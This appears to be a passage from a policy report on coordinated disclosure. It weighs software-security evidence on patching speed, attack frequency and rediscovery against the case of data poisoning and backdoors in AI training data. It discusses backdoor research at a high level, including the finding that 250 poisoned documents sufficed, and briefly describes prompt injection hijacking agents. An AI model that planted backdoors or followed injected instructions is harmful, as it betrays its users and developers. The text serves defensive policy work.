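| Clearinghouse, 2026 | All affected developers and relevant governments hear at the same time | A limited embargo with reasonable time for a fix | Designed for jailbreaks, which developers can usually fix |

All four are mainly about the behaviour of finished models, so they suit poisoning research poorly. Under coordinated flaw disclosure, a finder has to show that a model contradicts its card. Researchers who poison a model they trained themselves have not shown this about any other developer's model. A developer could also write on its card that it trains on web text and cannot rule out backdoors. This would warn users, but the developer would then have no duty to act on reports of backdoors. The panel could still recommend interim protections or publication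 if it thought the possible harm was serious enough, but only for uses of the model that had become common.

FLARE-AI comes closest to solving the problem of multiple recipients, because it suggests which organisations should receive a report when the report names a model. But a poisoning method may affect many pipelines without having been shown to affect a particular model, and the finder would then have to work out the list of recipients alone. Longpre and colleagues leave for future work the flaws that spread through shared training data or through adapting existing models, which are the main ways that poisoning spreads.

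The clearinghouse would relieve the finder of that task. But its embargo ends once developers have had time to make a fix, and with poisoning, someone would have to decide what counts as a fix.

### What AI vendors agree to receive

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors, including developers of large models and makers of coding assistants and data tools. They found a policy or at least a contact address for 168. The other 96, or 36%, had no public channel for reporting a flaw. About 40% of the vendors paid for valid reports.

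Only 48 vendors, or 18%, specifically mentioned AI flaws, and very few of those mentioned data poisoning, which six policies put in scope and one excluded. Vendors that address poisoning thus seem willing to receive reports of it, more so than reports of jailbreaks, which three policies accepted and eight excluded. But a vendor that accepts reports of poisoning may mean attacks on its own systems, and might reject a general laboratory result.

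A vendor whose policy omits AI may still act on a report. Piao and colleagues note that Cursor, which makes coding software, fixed AI flaws that its policy did not cover. But researchers cannot tell in advance which vendors will do this. The study also had no access to private programmes.

Developers of large models were better prepared than other vendors. Only 8% had no reporting channel, and nearly half mentioned AI flaws. Among vendors of data science and machine-learning platforms, 68% had no channel. Customers use these platforms to prepare data and train models, so a researcher who found a way to introduce poisoned data through one would often have nobody to tell.

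Many companies build products on another company's model. A researcher who finds a backdoor in such a product may not know who developed the model. Piao and colleagues recommend that the company selling the product either forward reports to the model's developer or say publicly which model it uses.

Some vendors refuse reports because they cannot repair the flaw. OpenAI said in its policy that model safety issues do not suit a bug bounty because they "cannot be fixed directly". That is a reasonable basis for not paying for such reports, but vendors should still read them, because they may be able to protect their next model even if they cannot repair the current one.

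Telling several vendors does not guarantee a response either. Piao and colleagues recall that Boucher and colleagues told the makers of various commercial language systems about an attack that used a single invisible change to the text. Boucher's team heard little back, and most of the companies did not fix the problem at the time.

### Who is left outside

Private warnings are harder to keep secret when more people need them. Ten datasets have only a small group of maintainers, but warning everyone who trains on web text would mean telling dozens of organisations. Elias Levy's experience with closed security lists in the 1990s suggests that some would leak the warning. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central store of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers. FLARE-AI therefore keeps no copies of reports, although each recipient still has one.

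A finder could reduce the risk by sending most affected parties only the results and a description of the attack route, and giving the full method to the few teams that need it to test their filters. This would be safer, but fewer teams would have the full method, and the largest companies would probably get it first. Those companies have already agreed to share information about flaws as members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to use the agreement more and to publish how much they use it.

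A small developer outside that group would learn of a new attack only when it became public, while its larger competitors could check their data for the attack before then. FLARE-AI lets a finder include smaller developers, but Longpre and colleagues worry that its machine-readable reports will mostly help organisations with the staff to process them.

People who use open-weight models are even harder to include. After a US government evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, warned that organisations receiving reports of AI-related flaws now have to allow for adapted versions that nobody controls. The people running those versions can hear of a flaw only when everyone else does. A private period before publication therefore only delays the news for them, unless the developer uses it to prepare a fix they can install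 or guidance they can follow.

### A deadline without a patch

A disclosure deadline puts pressure on a dataset maintainer much as it does on a software vendor, because the maintainer can add hashes in time. It puts little pressure on a developer whose only real remedy is to retrain a frontier model, because everyone knows the developer could not meet it.

A developer in that position has good reason to ask for more time, and could keep asking. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that Anthropic's agreement forbids participants to reveal jailbreaks without the company's consent, even those it has already fixed. They also cite legal scholars who warn that a company may avoid documenting its models' risks because the record could help people sue it. A developer might therefore prefer not to acknowledge a report.

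A deadline is useful even when no patch is possible, because it limits how long a warning stays private. Without one, telling the affected parties first can turn into withholding the findings for as long as the developer chooses. CERT/CC's practice of counting the days from the first attempt at contact would suit poisoning reports well. The right number of days is less clear, but it should depend on what the recipients could do with the head start. A website operator changing its posting rules needs far less time than a developer preparing a new training run.

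### Failures that do not need a private warning

Some security researchers think private reporting is the wrong response to weaknesses that nobody can remove. *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* makes this case about prompt injection, in which instructions in text that an AI agent reads, such as a web page, hijack the agent. Vendors ask researchers to report each successful example privately so that the vendor can block it. According to the essay, someone then finds another that works, often the same day, and users who hear that the vendor has "fixed" the problem believe they are safer than they are.

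The essay recommends treating prompt injections like malware. When security companies find a new virus, they share its fingerprint publicly so that everyone can block it, rather than privately reporting it to Microsoft as a flaw in Windows. Nobody expects this to end viruses. The essay would reserve private disclosure for mistakes in an agent's design, which a vendor may have made unknowingly and can correct.

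Cattell and colleagues argue the other side, in favor of formal reporting, but make a similar distinction. Users expect a spam filter to miss some messages, so a report of one missed message is of little use, and even thousands may only add to the next round of training data. A report is valuable when it describes an easy and repeatable way past the filter. They add that some failures are unacceptable even once, and a working backdoor in a released model would surely be one.

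The comparison with malware applies only partly to poisoning. Trying another prompt takes little effort, but developing a reliable new poisoning method may take months of work and many training runs, so publishing it could give attackers a method they would not quickly have found themselves. Publishing fingerprints of known poisoned files and models would help people avoid them without revealing how to make one, but an attacker could alter a file slightly so that it no longer matches and upload it again.

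Much poisoning research does not require a private warning. Another experiment showing that planted text can influence a small model gives developers nothing to repair, and an embargo would mainly delay other researchers. But if people are downloading a poisoned dataset today, its host should be told first, so that it can remove the dataset before attackers learn from the announcement where to find it.

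## Does disclosure make defenders act sooner?

Supporters of open publication and supporters of deadlines both assume that vendors fix a flaw sooner when the public knows about it or soon will. In 2001, Schneier had only a rough before-and-after comparison to support this. Economists later tried to measure the effect for individual flaws.

### Patching before and after disclosure

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq. They estimated the chance that a vendor would release a patch on a given day if it had not already done so, and how that chance changed once the flaw was public. They used this method because a simple average of patching times could not account for flaws that had no patch when the study ended or that became public partway through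 the wait.

Disclosure raised a vendor's chance of releasing a patch on any given day by 137%, so a 1% chance would become about 2.4%. In the conference version of the paper, Arora and colleagues also estimated that instant disclosure, with no private warning, brought patches forward by almost 29 days. The journal version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), reports essentially the same increase in the chance of a patch, at nearly two and a half times.

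Vendors patched severe flaws faster than minor ones, and open-source vendors patched faster than others. Vendors also patched faster when CERT/CC had handled the flaw. Arora and colleagues thought this might be because CERT/CC communicated better with vendors and gave them useful analysis. If so, a vendor's speed depends partly on who reports the flaw, which is a reason to use a coordinator whether or not the finder also sets a deadline.

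### The same data, read differently

Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalysed the data the researchers released, which covers 2001 to 2003. In its first plot, public flaws went unpatched for longer than flaws that only the vendor knew about, which seems to contradict the original study.

The blog's explanation is that finders tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately, and vendors repair dangerous flaws first. Privately reported flaws would then be fixed faster even if secrecy didn't help. Timing can also distort the comparison, because the longer a vendor takes to patch a flaw, the more chance it has to become public before the repair. The public group would therefore include more of the slow repairs.

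The blog's author used a Cox model, a standard method for estimating how quickly an event such as a patch occurs, to account for severity, year and type of vendor. The author concluded that vendors took about 35% longer to patch privately reported flaws, with a difference of about 90% for minor flaws and 13% for severe ones. The model explained little of the variation, and the author called the averaging "hand waving". A later version put the difference at 63%.

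The blog's table does not seem to support this conclusion. In a Cox model, a positive coefficient means the event, here a patch, happens sooner. The coefficients for severity and open-source vendors are positive, which agrees with the original study. The average effect of private reporting is also positive, which would mean vendors patched privately reported flaws faster. Unless the variable is mislabelled, the blog's conclusion is backwards.

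The effect also changes from year to year. For flaws of average severity, the table's coefficients imply that private flaws were patched at nearly three times the rate of public ones in 2001, about 1.4 times in 2002 and about 0.7 times in 2003. Only the 2003 figure fits the view that publicity speeds up patching. The answer therefore depends heavily on the adjustments, though this doesn't overturn the original study, which used its own model.

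### A deadline introduced overnight

A sudden policy change gives a cleaner comparison, because the researcher doesn't have to explain why some flaws became public and others did not. The Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) buys flaws from the people who find them and reports them to vendors. On 4 August 2010, it announced that it would publish a flaw after six months even if the vendor had no patch. In *Are Vulnerability Disclosure Deadlines Justified?*, McQueen, Wright and Wellman (2011) compared flaws ZDI reported about nine months before the announcement with flaws it reported just after.

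| | Before the deadline | After the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported | 56 | 81 |
| Median time from report to patch or publication | 190 days | 118 days |
| Share taking more than six months | 51.8% | 25.9% |
| Flaws announced without a patch | 1 | 12 |

A fall this large in the share of late flaws would occur by chance about once in a thousand times if the deadline had made no difference. Vendors patched nine of the 21 late flaws in the second group within a month after the deadline, because ZDI gave some vendors extra time. Other things may have changed in 2010, but this is better evidence than a comparison of flaws that finders chose to publish with those they kept private.

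The deadline also had a drawback. ZDI announced about 15% of the flaws in the second group without a patch, compared with about 2% in the first. Both users and attackers learned from these announcements that the products were vulnerable.

McQueen and colleagues found no firm evidence for or against deadlines of 45 or 60 days. Of 473 flaws that ZDI handled, vendors dealt with only 17% within 60 days. Wright, one of the three researchers, later wrote in a thesis that there was no evidence that periods under six months were effective.

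Google Project Zero has since shown that large vendors can usually work faster than that. Of the 376 flaws it reported under its 90-day deadline between 2019 and 2021, vendors had fixed 93.4% by the time Schoen (2022) reviewed the record. In the 2026 table on Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page, last updated on 3 November, the median time for the 57 resolved reports was 42 days. That figure excludes more than 40 reports that were still open. Six more had passed their deadline without a fix, five of them in Google's own Android and Pixel products. These figures don't prove that the deadline made vendors faster, because Project Zero has no comparable group of flaws without one.

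### Why a vendor left alone is slow

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, by Arora, Telang and Xu, offers an explanation for the effect. In their model, a vendor decides when to release a patch, and a planner acting for society decides how long to keep the flaw secret (the "protected period"). Without a deadline, the vendor releases the patch later than would be best for society.

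A vendor pays the full cost of hurrying but suffers only part of the harm from delay. Suppose a flaw costs users $100,000 for every week it stays open, and $10,000 of that reaches the vendor through lost business. The vendor will not spend $30,000 to finish the patch a week earlier, even though users would save $100,000. A publication date gives the vendor more reason to hurry, because attacks become more likely after that date and angry customers will blame the vendor. A planner who weighs users' losses as well as the vendor's would therefore shorten the period before publication to get the patch sooner, but would not eliminate it, because publishing before the patch is ready exposes everyone.

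When Arora, Telang and Xu let the vendor in their model choose the patch's quality, a longer protected period did not always improve it, although vendors often say that rushed patches are bad. They also considered workarounds, which are steps users can take without a patch, such as switching off a feature. Workarounds let the planner publish earlier, but this can raise total harm because users who cannot apply the workaround are then exposed for longer.

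The model's case for a short protected period depends on the vendor being able to respond. If no amount of money would produce a patch, a deadline cannot make one arrive sooner, and publishing helps only by letting users protect themselves. If users can't do that either, publishing does only harm in the model. Swire reached the same conclusion about flaws that defenders can do nothing about.

A developer can retrain a poisoned model, but retraining is expensive. A disclosure deadline is more likely to affect less expensive work, such as changing a filter before the next training run. The warning needs to arrive before the developer finalizes the dataset for that run. If it arrives a week later, it may not help the next model.

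Vendors respond to other kinds of pressure too. *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities* (Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues, 2012) found that vendors patched faster under legislative pressure. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) found that vendors patched a flaw sooner when other companies' products also had it, even when those companies sold to different markets. AI developers who train on the same web text also share a weakness, but competition will push them less to fix it if customers cannot see which developers have done so.

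### When finding flaws is easy and fixing them is not

The studies from the 2000s looked at vendors that could usually make a patch and had to decide when. In 2026, AI finds so many flaws that some maintainers cannot keep up.

Microsoft has so far coped with the rise in the number of flaws being found. Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day*, reports that its October update fixed 1,413 flaws. It fixed 1,261 in all of 2020, its previous record year. Krebs (2026), in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, reports that the September total of nearly 1,000 was already about ten times the usual monthly number, and that Microsoft attributes the number of flaws found to language models. A large vendor can evidently repair far more than it used to. Only one of the October flaws was known to be under attack, so public exploitation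 does not explain the increase.

Open-source projects, many of which rely on volunteers, have had more trouble fixing reported flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source groups access to its Mythos model to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic itself also reports flaws to open-source projects and keeps a public ledger of them. In September the security company VulnCheck counted 202 flaws marked as fixed and 2,096 reported to maintainers without a recorded fix (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). By November the number marked as fixed had risen to 217 and the number without a recorded fix to 4,866 (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*).

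Of the flaws that had reached maintainers by November, the ledger listed about 4% as fixed. Critics sometimes compare the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings that VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) took from the ledger. That makes the repair rate look lower than it is, because maintainers cannot fix what nobody has reported to them. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), the company's staff had been able to review only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates by October.

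Even 4% may be too low. The ledger was not updated from May until early September, so it may be missing some fixes. Many of the reports were also too recent to have passed a 90-day deadline. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German check of VulnCheck's figures, adds that the ledger covers only open-source software and omits whatever partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products. Still, maintainers received thousands of reports in two months, and some were wrong. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's new scanning service, according to VulnCheck.

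Publicity can persuade a vendor to fix one flaw before another, but it doesn't give a volunteer more time. If finders enforced a 90-day deadline on every report in such a backlog, they would probably publish many more unpatched flaws, as ZDI did on a small scale in 2011. The effect that Arora and colleagues measured may therefore now be weaker for small projects but still hold for companies that can hire people or run their own AI tools.

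AI developers differ in the same way. A frontier developer has the staff to study a new poisoning method and change its filters, but the maintainer of a small public dataset may not. That maintainer may benefit more from a researcher who supplies a fix, as the researchers did for the image datasets, than from one who sets a deadline.

### Releasing a patch and installing it

A patch protects users only once they install it. *The Attack of the Clones* tracked 1,593 flaws in ten common Windows programs, including browsers and document readers, on 8.4 million computers. When an exploit for a flaw appeared, typically no more than 14% of the vulnerable computers had the patch, though programs that updated themselves did better.

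Companies can also be slow to install updates because their security teams often test each one first, and Krebs reports that Microsoft's very large updates have added to the strain. Kenna Security, which sells software for ranking flaws by risk, and the Cyentia Institute studied 473 exploited flaws. In about nine of the 15 months the study covered, attackers exploited flaws at a higher rate than companies patched them, according to Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*. When someone had published an exploit before the patch, attackers led for 12 of the 15 months, according to Cyentia Institute's *I once called vuln researchers NVPs are they MVPs instead*.

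Kenna Security's *Responsible Exposure?* concludes that publishing an exploit before a patch exists does not make companies feel more urgency. These companies are the software vendors' customers, and they can only wait for the patch and then find time to install it. The result is compatible with the finding that disclosure speeds up vendors, who have to write the patch and can be embarrassed into writing it sooner.

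Project Zero now tries to record both when a vendor releases a fix and when the first known user device receives it. The second date is "Unknown" for 46 of the 57 reports resolved in 2026. In the other 11 cases, the device received the fix on the day the vendor released it. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency 2025* lists a case in which Samsung fixed a flaw on 7 October 2025 and the first known phone received the fix on 28 October. Such a delay is unsurprising because Android passes through several companies before it reaches a phone.

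Developers that serve their own models largely avoid this delay, but their users may still wait months to benefit from a new defense. Although a developer may add a filter within days of reading about an attack, the filter helps users only when the developer releases a model trained on the filtered data.

### What would show the same effect in AI

Nobody has measured whether disclosure makes defenders act sooner against poisoning, as Arora and colleagues did for software. A similar study would need to know when developers learned of an attack, when it became public, and when they made any changes in response, either to data filtering or to provenance (the records of where each piece of training data came from and whether anyone has altered it). It would also need the date of the first model trained with those changes, to separate the release of a fix from its installation.

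A change that follows a paper is weak evidence on its own that the paper caused it, because developers revise their filters for nearly every new model. The evidence would be stronger if the new filter addressed the specific route the paper described, and if several developers added it soon after publication but not in the months before. Comparing published attacks with similar ones that researchers reported only privately would be better still. The six image datasets that added hashes do not provide this comparison, because their maintainers received a private warning and a ready-made fix as well as the paper.

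Whether defenders act sooner after disclosure is easiest to check with open datasets, since their maintainers publish successive versions and often the filtering code, so outsiders can see when a rule was added. Frontier developers seldom publish either, and keeping their filters secret has some value to them. They could still announce when they began checking for a certain kind of attack, without giving the settings, or show an auditor a dated log of changes. This would also help customers distinguish such a developer from a competitor that had read the same paper and done nothing.

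## Does disclosure bring attacks, and would attackers have found the flaw anyway?

Publication may make vendors act sooner but still do more harm than good if it brings attacks that would not otherwise have happened. The harm depends on how many attacks follow and whether attackers would have found the flaw without help. Researchers have tried to measure both for software, but this is difficult because attackers don't report what they know.

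### Fourteen decoy computers

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, studied traffic to 14 honeypots, which are computers that researchers put online for attackers to find. Honeypots have no ordinary users, so any traffic to them is suspicious. The machines ran several operating systems, and the study covered nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003.

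The researchers chose 328 flaws at random from a public database. They compared recorded traffic with signatures, patterns that identify an attempt to exploit a particular flaw. For each period, they classed every flaw as secret, published without a patch, or patched. All the "secret" flaws became public later, so the researchers knew what to look for when they searched the stored traffic for attacks that came before publication.

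Attacks turned up in 153 of the 2,952 combinations of flaw and period, and in 37 of those the flaw was still secret. One attack came 453 days before publication. On a simple average, secret flaws drew slightly more attacks than published ones, at 0.55 per machine per day against 0.45, while patched flaws drew 0.07. But this comparison is weak evidence of the effect of publishing, because some flaws attract more interest than others. The first period also raised the average for secret flaws considerably, with 2.38 attacks a day compared with 0.11 in the second period.

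To get round this, the researchers used three methods to study how attacks on the same flaw changed when its status changed.

| Method | Effect of publishing a secret flaw | Effect of patching a published flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Change between periods, compared with flaws whose status stayed the same | 0.74 more attacks a day | 0.48 fewer |
| Regression allowing for fixed differences between flaws | 0.11 more | 0.17 more |
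| Regression also allowing for time since publication and patching | A sharp rise, then a slow decline | About 31 fewer |

All three methods suggest that publishing a flaw brings attacks. Their results for patches conflict, even on whether a patch raises or lowers the number of attacks. The estimated sizes of the effects are also unreliable. A drop of 31 attacks a day is hard to take literally when the simple averages were all below one. Attackers used only 44 of the 328 flaws during the study, so a few heavily attacked flaws could account for much of the result.

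The delay before the first attack averaged 40 days when a flaw was published without a patch and 16 days when a patch came with it. Arora and colleagues concluded that patches help attackers write exploits, as Christey and Wysopal had warned in 2002. Poisoning has no patch for attackers to study, but a developer that releases a new data filter gives them something similar.

Honeypots count attempted attacks but don't measure damage. They also miss attacks aimed at a particular organisation, and attackers who know of a secret flaw have good reason to save it for a valuable target. The study therefore probably understates how much attackers use flaws before publication.

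*Impact of Vulnerability Disclosure and Patch Availability* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2004), an earlier paper by an overlapping team, looked at vendors and attackers together. Vendors responded quickly to instant disclosure, as Schneier expected, but attacks also became more frequent, as Culp expected, before declining over time.

### More attacks, or earlier ones

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compared fully disclosed flaws with flaws disclosed through more limited channels. After full disclosure, attacks spread faster and reached a larger share of the possible targets, and the first attack was more likely to come on any given day.

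The total number of attacks, however, did not change, according to a seminar summary from Temple University. Attackers started earlier and lost interest earlier. Full disclosure can still do harm, because more machines are unpatched when attacks come early. But counting attacks in the weeks after publication exaggerates the effect, since some of them would have come later anyway.

The effect was larger when finders were reporting more flaws overall, possibly because defenders were busier or because attackers with many flaws to choose from preferred those that came with instructions. Either explanation would make full disclosure riskier now than when Mitra and Ransbotham did their research, because finders now report far more flaws.

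In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitras of the security company Symantec searched records from 11 million computers for malicious files that had exploited a flaw before its publication. They found 18 such flaws, 11 of which were not previously known to have been exploited that early. The attacks had gone on for an average of 312 days before publication. Afterwards, the number of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times.

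The 312 days support Schneier's claim that attackers sometimes know of a flaw for months before the vendor does, and the increase supports Culp's claim that publication arms many more attackers. A small group with a secret exploit usually has reason to use it sparingly. Once the flaw is public, the group has less reason to hold back, and other attackers can exploit it too.

### Attacks that nobody sees

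All these studies have a selection problem, because an attack is much easier to recognise once the flaw is public. The people who write security software need to know what to look for, and an administrator who finds a damaged machine may not know how the intruder got in. If the number of recorded attacks rises after publication, part of the rise may come from better detection.

Searching old records with new signatures, as Arora and Bilge and their colleagues did, removes only some of this bias, because the researchers could search only for flaws that eventually became public. An attacker who found a flaw in 2003 and kept it secret does not appear in these figures. Attacks can also lead to disclosure, since people sometimes discover and publish a flaw because they noticed an attack that uses it.

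The problem is worse for poisoning, because even someone who sets off a backdoor may see only a strange answer. If researchers publish a new method and developers then search their data for it, the number of known cases will probably rise even if no attacker has read the paper.

### Fewer than two in a hundred

Attackers ignore most published flaws. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, a report by the French technology site Clubic, gives figures from VulnCheck. The number of flaws recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, and the share that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%, which would be about 1,400 flaws. Because the total had more than doubled while the share held steady, the number of exploited flaws must have roughly doubled too.

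Attackers who exploit a flaw often start at once. Of the flaws that VulnCheck first learned in 2025 were being exploited, attackers had started using about 29% on or before the day the flaw was entered in the public catalogue, compared with about 24% in 2024. Publication cannot have prompted attacks that came before it, although word of some flaws may have spread before the official entry. For the other 71%, publication may have helped attackers.

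AI has made it easier to turn a description of a flaw into a working exploit. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), Richard Fang and colleagues tested a GPT-4 agent on 15 known flaws. The agent exploited 87% of them within five tries when given their public descriptions, but only 7% without the descriptions.

That agent's success depended almost entirely on the description, which is an argument for withholding it. But models have improved greatly since 2024 and now find thousands of flaws without a description, as Project Glasswing has shown. AI therefore makes a published description more dangerous, but it also makes attackers more likely to find the flaw without one.

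### Rescorla's argument

Eric Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004) centers on whether attackers would have found a flaw anyway. Rescorla doubted that finding and fixing flaws before attackers find them was worth the effort, though most people in the disclosure debate assumed that friendly researchers should do it.

He compared two histories of the same flaw. In one, a friendly researcher finds it and tells the vendor, who publishes the flaw and the patch together. Attacks begin on that day, because many users are slow to install the patch. In the other, an attacker finds the flaw and uses it privately, perhaps with a few associates, until someone notices. The vendor then publishes a patch, and the same public wave of attacks follows, so the two histories differ only in the period of private use.

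Suppose that private use costs A and the public wave costs B. A researcher who discloses a flaw brings about the public wave, at a cost of B. A researcher who says nothing risks both costs, but only if an attacker later finds the same flaw. If the chance of that is p, disclosure reduces the expected harm only when

p × (A + B) > B.

If the public wave of attacks would cost $1 million and private use of the flaw another $200,000, disclosure would save money only if the chance of an attacker finding the flaw were above 83%. Rescorla deliberately made this test easy to pass, for example by assuming that anyone who rediscovered a flaw would be an attacker, though it might well be another friendly researcher.

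He then tried to estimate p. If a program contains a fixed number of flaws and people find them in random order, the chance that someone will find a particular flaw is at most the share of the program's flaws that people ever find. Finding and fixing flaws should also leave fewer to find, so new discoveries should become rarer as a program ages. If they don't, the program must contain a very large number of flaws, and two people will seldom find the same one.

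Rescorla used a public database of flaws to check whether people found new flaws less often over time in four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. He found no clear sign of a decline. He also grouped flaws by the year programmers introduced them, from 1997 to 2000, and only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. When he pooled all 1,391 flaws, which he knew would exaggerate the decline, it still took about two and a half years to find half of them.

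Finally, Rescorla supposed that attackers would eventually find every flaw. Even then, disclosure might not be worthwhile, because most people would rather suffer a loss later than now, a preference economists express as a discount rate. At a rate of 3% a year, he calculated, disclosure would be worthwhile only if discovery by an attacker were at least about 12% more costly than discovery by a friendly researcher. At 12% a year, it would have to be about 52% more costly. He thought even the smaller difference in cost was unlikely, because an attacker who used a flaw widely would soon reveal it.

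He concluded that the evidence did not show that finding and publishing flaws was worth the effort, a weaker claim than that it was harmful. He also limited his argument to routine reports of familiar kinds of flaw, and wrote that research into new classes of flaw and into defences might "very well be worthwhile". Much poisoning research fits this exception, at least when it reveals something new about how models learn.

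### The replies

Rescorla announced the paper on Bugtraq in January 2004, and subscribers replied within hours. Benjamin Franz objected to its assumption that private use of a flaw does less damage than the wave of attacks after disclosure. He thought this assumption nearly decided the result in advance, because one worm using an unknown flaw could do as much damage as thousands or even millions of ordinary break-ins, so a single worm could reverse the paper's conclusion.

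Birger Toedtmann later made a similar point on a cryptography mailing list. Rescorla replied that he had not assumed any particular ratio of costs and had only worked out the ratio a supporter of disclosure must believe in. He added that users patch so slowly that a worm released five days after the patch would do nearly as much damage as one released before it. All the major worms up to then had used known flaws.

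Rescorla's reply is sound, since the formula sets no limit on A and a reader who fears one catastrophic secret attack can put in a large number. But his doubts about whether A was large enough rested on how attackers had behaved so far, and a few years of experience may not include a rare disaster.

Kurt Seifried thought the question made no practical difference, because criminals, professional testers and companies selling security products would all go on looking for flaws whatever economists concluded. This makes Rescorla's low estimate of the chance of rediscovery less plausible, since the more people search, the more often they will find the same flaw. It doesn't refute Rescorla, though, because he was asking what friendly researchers should do.

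Daniel Whelan compared Rescorla to a man in a sinking boat who stops bailing because the water level hasn't fallen. The comparison would work if programmers had been adding flaws as fast as researchers removed them. Rescorla had tried to rule this out by studying single releases of each program, which gain few or no new flaws after they ship.

The most damaging objection was to the assumption that people find flaws in random order. Christopher Cramer, a security officer at Duke University, wrote that discoveries come in clusters, because when researchers recognise a new class of flaw, everyone starts checking old programs for it. His example was cross-site scripting, in which an attacker uses a trusted website to run code in a visitor's browser. Reports of it had multiplied over the previous two years.

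Thor Lancelot Simon said much the same from experience, that the bugs he found were very often ones others were likely to find. Rescorla agreed that the question needed more study, but pointed out that serious and fairly obvious flaws often survive for years in widely used programs. Both observations can be true, since a flaw may go unnoticed for ten years and then be found by three people within a month because someone has just published a new way of looking.

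### How often two people find the same flaw

Andy Ozment, in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), tested both parts of Rescorla's case. To see whether the supply of flaws runs down, he traced 39 flaws in the operating system OpenBSD to the dates when programmers wrote and repaired the faulty code. Two of the statistical models he tried fitted the data, and under both, researchers appeared to be using up the supply. Later work with a larger dataset also found a decline, but a slower one.

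To measure rediscovery, Ozment read Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004, in which the company sometimes thanked more than one person for the same flaw. He checked public reports or wrote to the finders to make sure they had not worked together. At least two people had independently found 14 of the 182 flaws with a named finder, or 7.7%. He could count only people who reported a flaw before Microsoft patched it, so the true rate was probably higher.

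In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) studied a much larger sample of 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if two separate parties had reported it, and 12.7% qualified. The rate was 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for the Android operating system, but only 3.5%, or two flaws out of 57, for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

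In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of repeat discoveries came within a month of the first report. This supports the idea that discoveries cluster, although the share is high partly because people have little reason to report a flaw after the patch is out.

Small decisions about counting affect these rates. Herr and colleagues published a first version in July 2017 and corrected it in October because Chrome's records included duplicates generated by Google's testing software. The correction lowered the Chrome and Firefox rates by about three percentage points each. Records also miss real cases of rediscovery. Two teams found the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only one.

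In the same year the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, reached a much lower figure. Its researchers obtained a private collection of about 200 flaws unknown to vendors, with exploits for them. According to Herr and colleagues, RAND found that outsiders discovered and published an average of 5.76% of these flaws within a year, and less than 1% within 90 days. Defense Daily's *RAND Study Finds Zero-Day Software Vulnerabilities Have A Lifespan of Almost Seven Years* reports that the average flaw remained unknown to the public for 6.9 years after its private discovery.

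| Study | Flaws examined | What counted as rediscovery | Rate | How many times costlier private use must be for disclosure to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozment | 182 in Microsoft products | A second independent report before the patch | 7.7% | 12 |
| Herr and colleagues | 2,679 in four open-source products | A second report by a different party | 12.7% | 7 |
| RAND | About 200 in a private collection | Public discovery within a year | 5.76% | 16 |

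The estimates differ mainly because the researchers studied different flaws. RAND's flaws came from a group that developed exploits for use, which has little interest in flaws that others are likely to find soon. Herr and colleagues studied flaws that people had reported to vendors, often for a reward, and rewards draw many people with similar tools to the same few products. RAND's study also counted a second discovery only if it became public, so it would have missed an intelligence agency that found one of the flaws and kept it secret.

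The last column of the table applies Rescorla's formula to each rate. Even at 12.7%, private use of a flaw would have to do about seven times as much harm as the public wave of attacks for disclosure to reduce the expected harm. Ozment was right that rediscovery is too common to ignore, but his figure alone does not overturn Rescorla's conclusion.

There are two reasons to be cautious about these multiples. Ozment and Herr counted rediscoveries over weeks or months, but an unpatched flaw may stay open for years, so the chance that someone rediscovers it during its lifetime is higher. The public wave of attacks has also become less damaging for many products since 2004. Rescorla noted that automatic patching would strengthen the case for disclosure, and browsers and phones now install most patches automatically.

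### Would attackers rediscover a poisoning method?

Nobody has measured how often people independently discover the same poisoning technique. It should happen less often than with software flaws because the experiments cost more. Few attackers could afford to repeat the 250-document study, while someone looking for browser flaws can test a guess in seconds.

However, an attacker may not need to repeat all of the research. Because 250 documents worked at every model size, the smallest experiment alone would have produced the same number. An attacker who ran only that experiment would not have known that the number held for larger models, but could have tried it on one. The expensive part of the research mattered more to developers, who needed good evidence before changing their plans.

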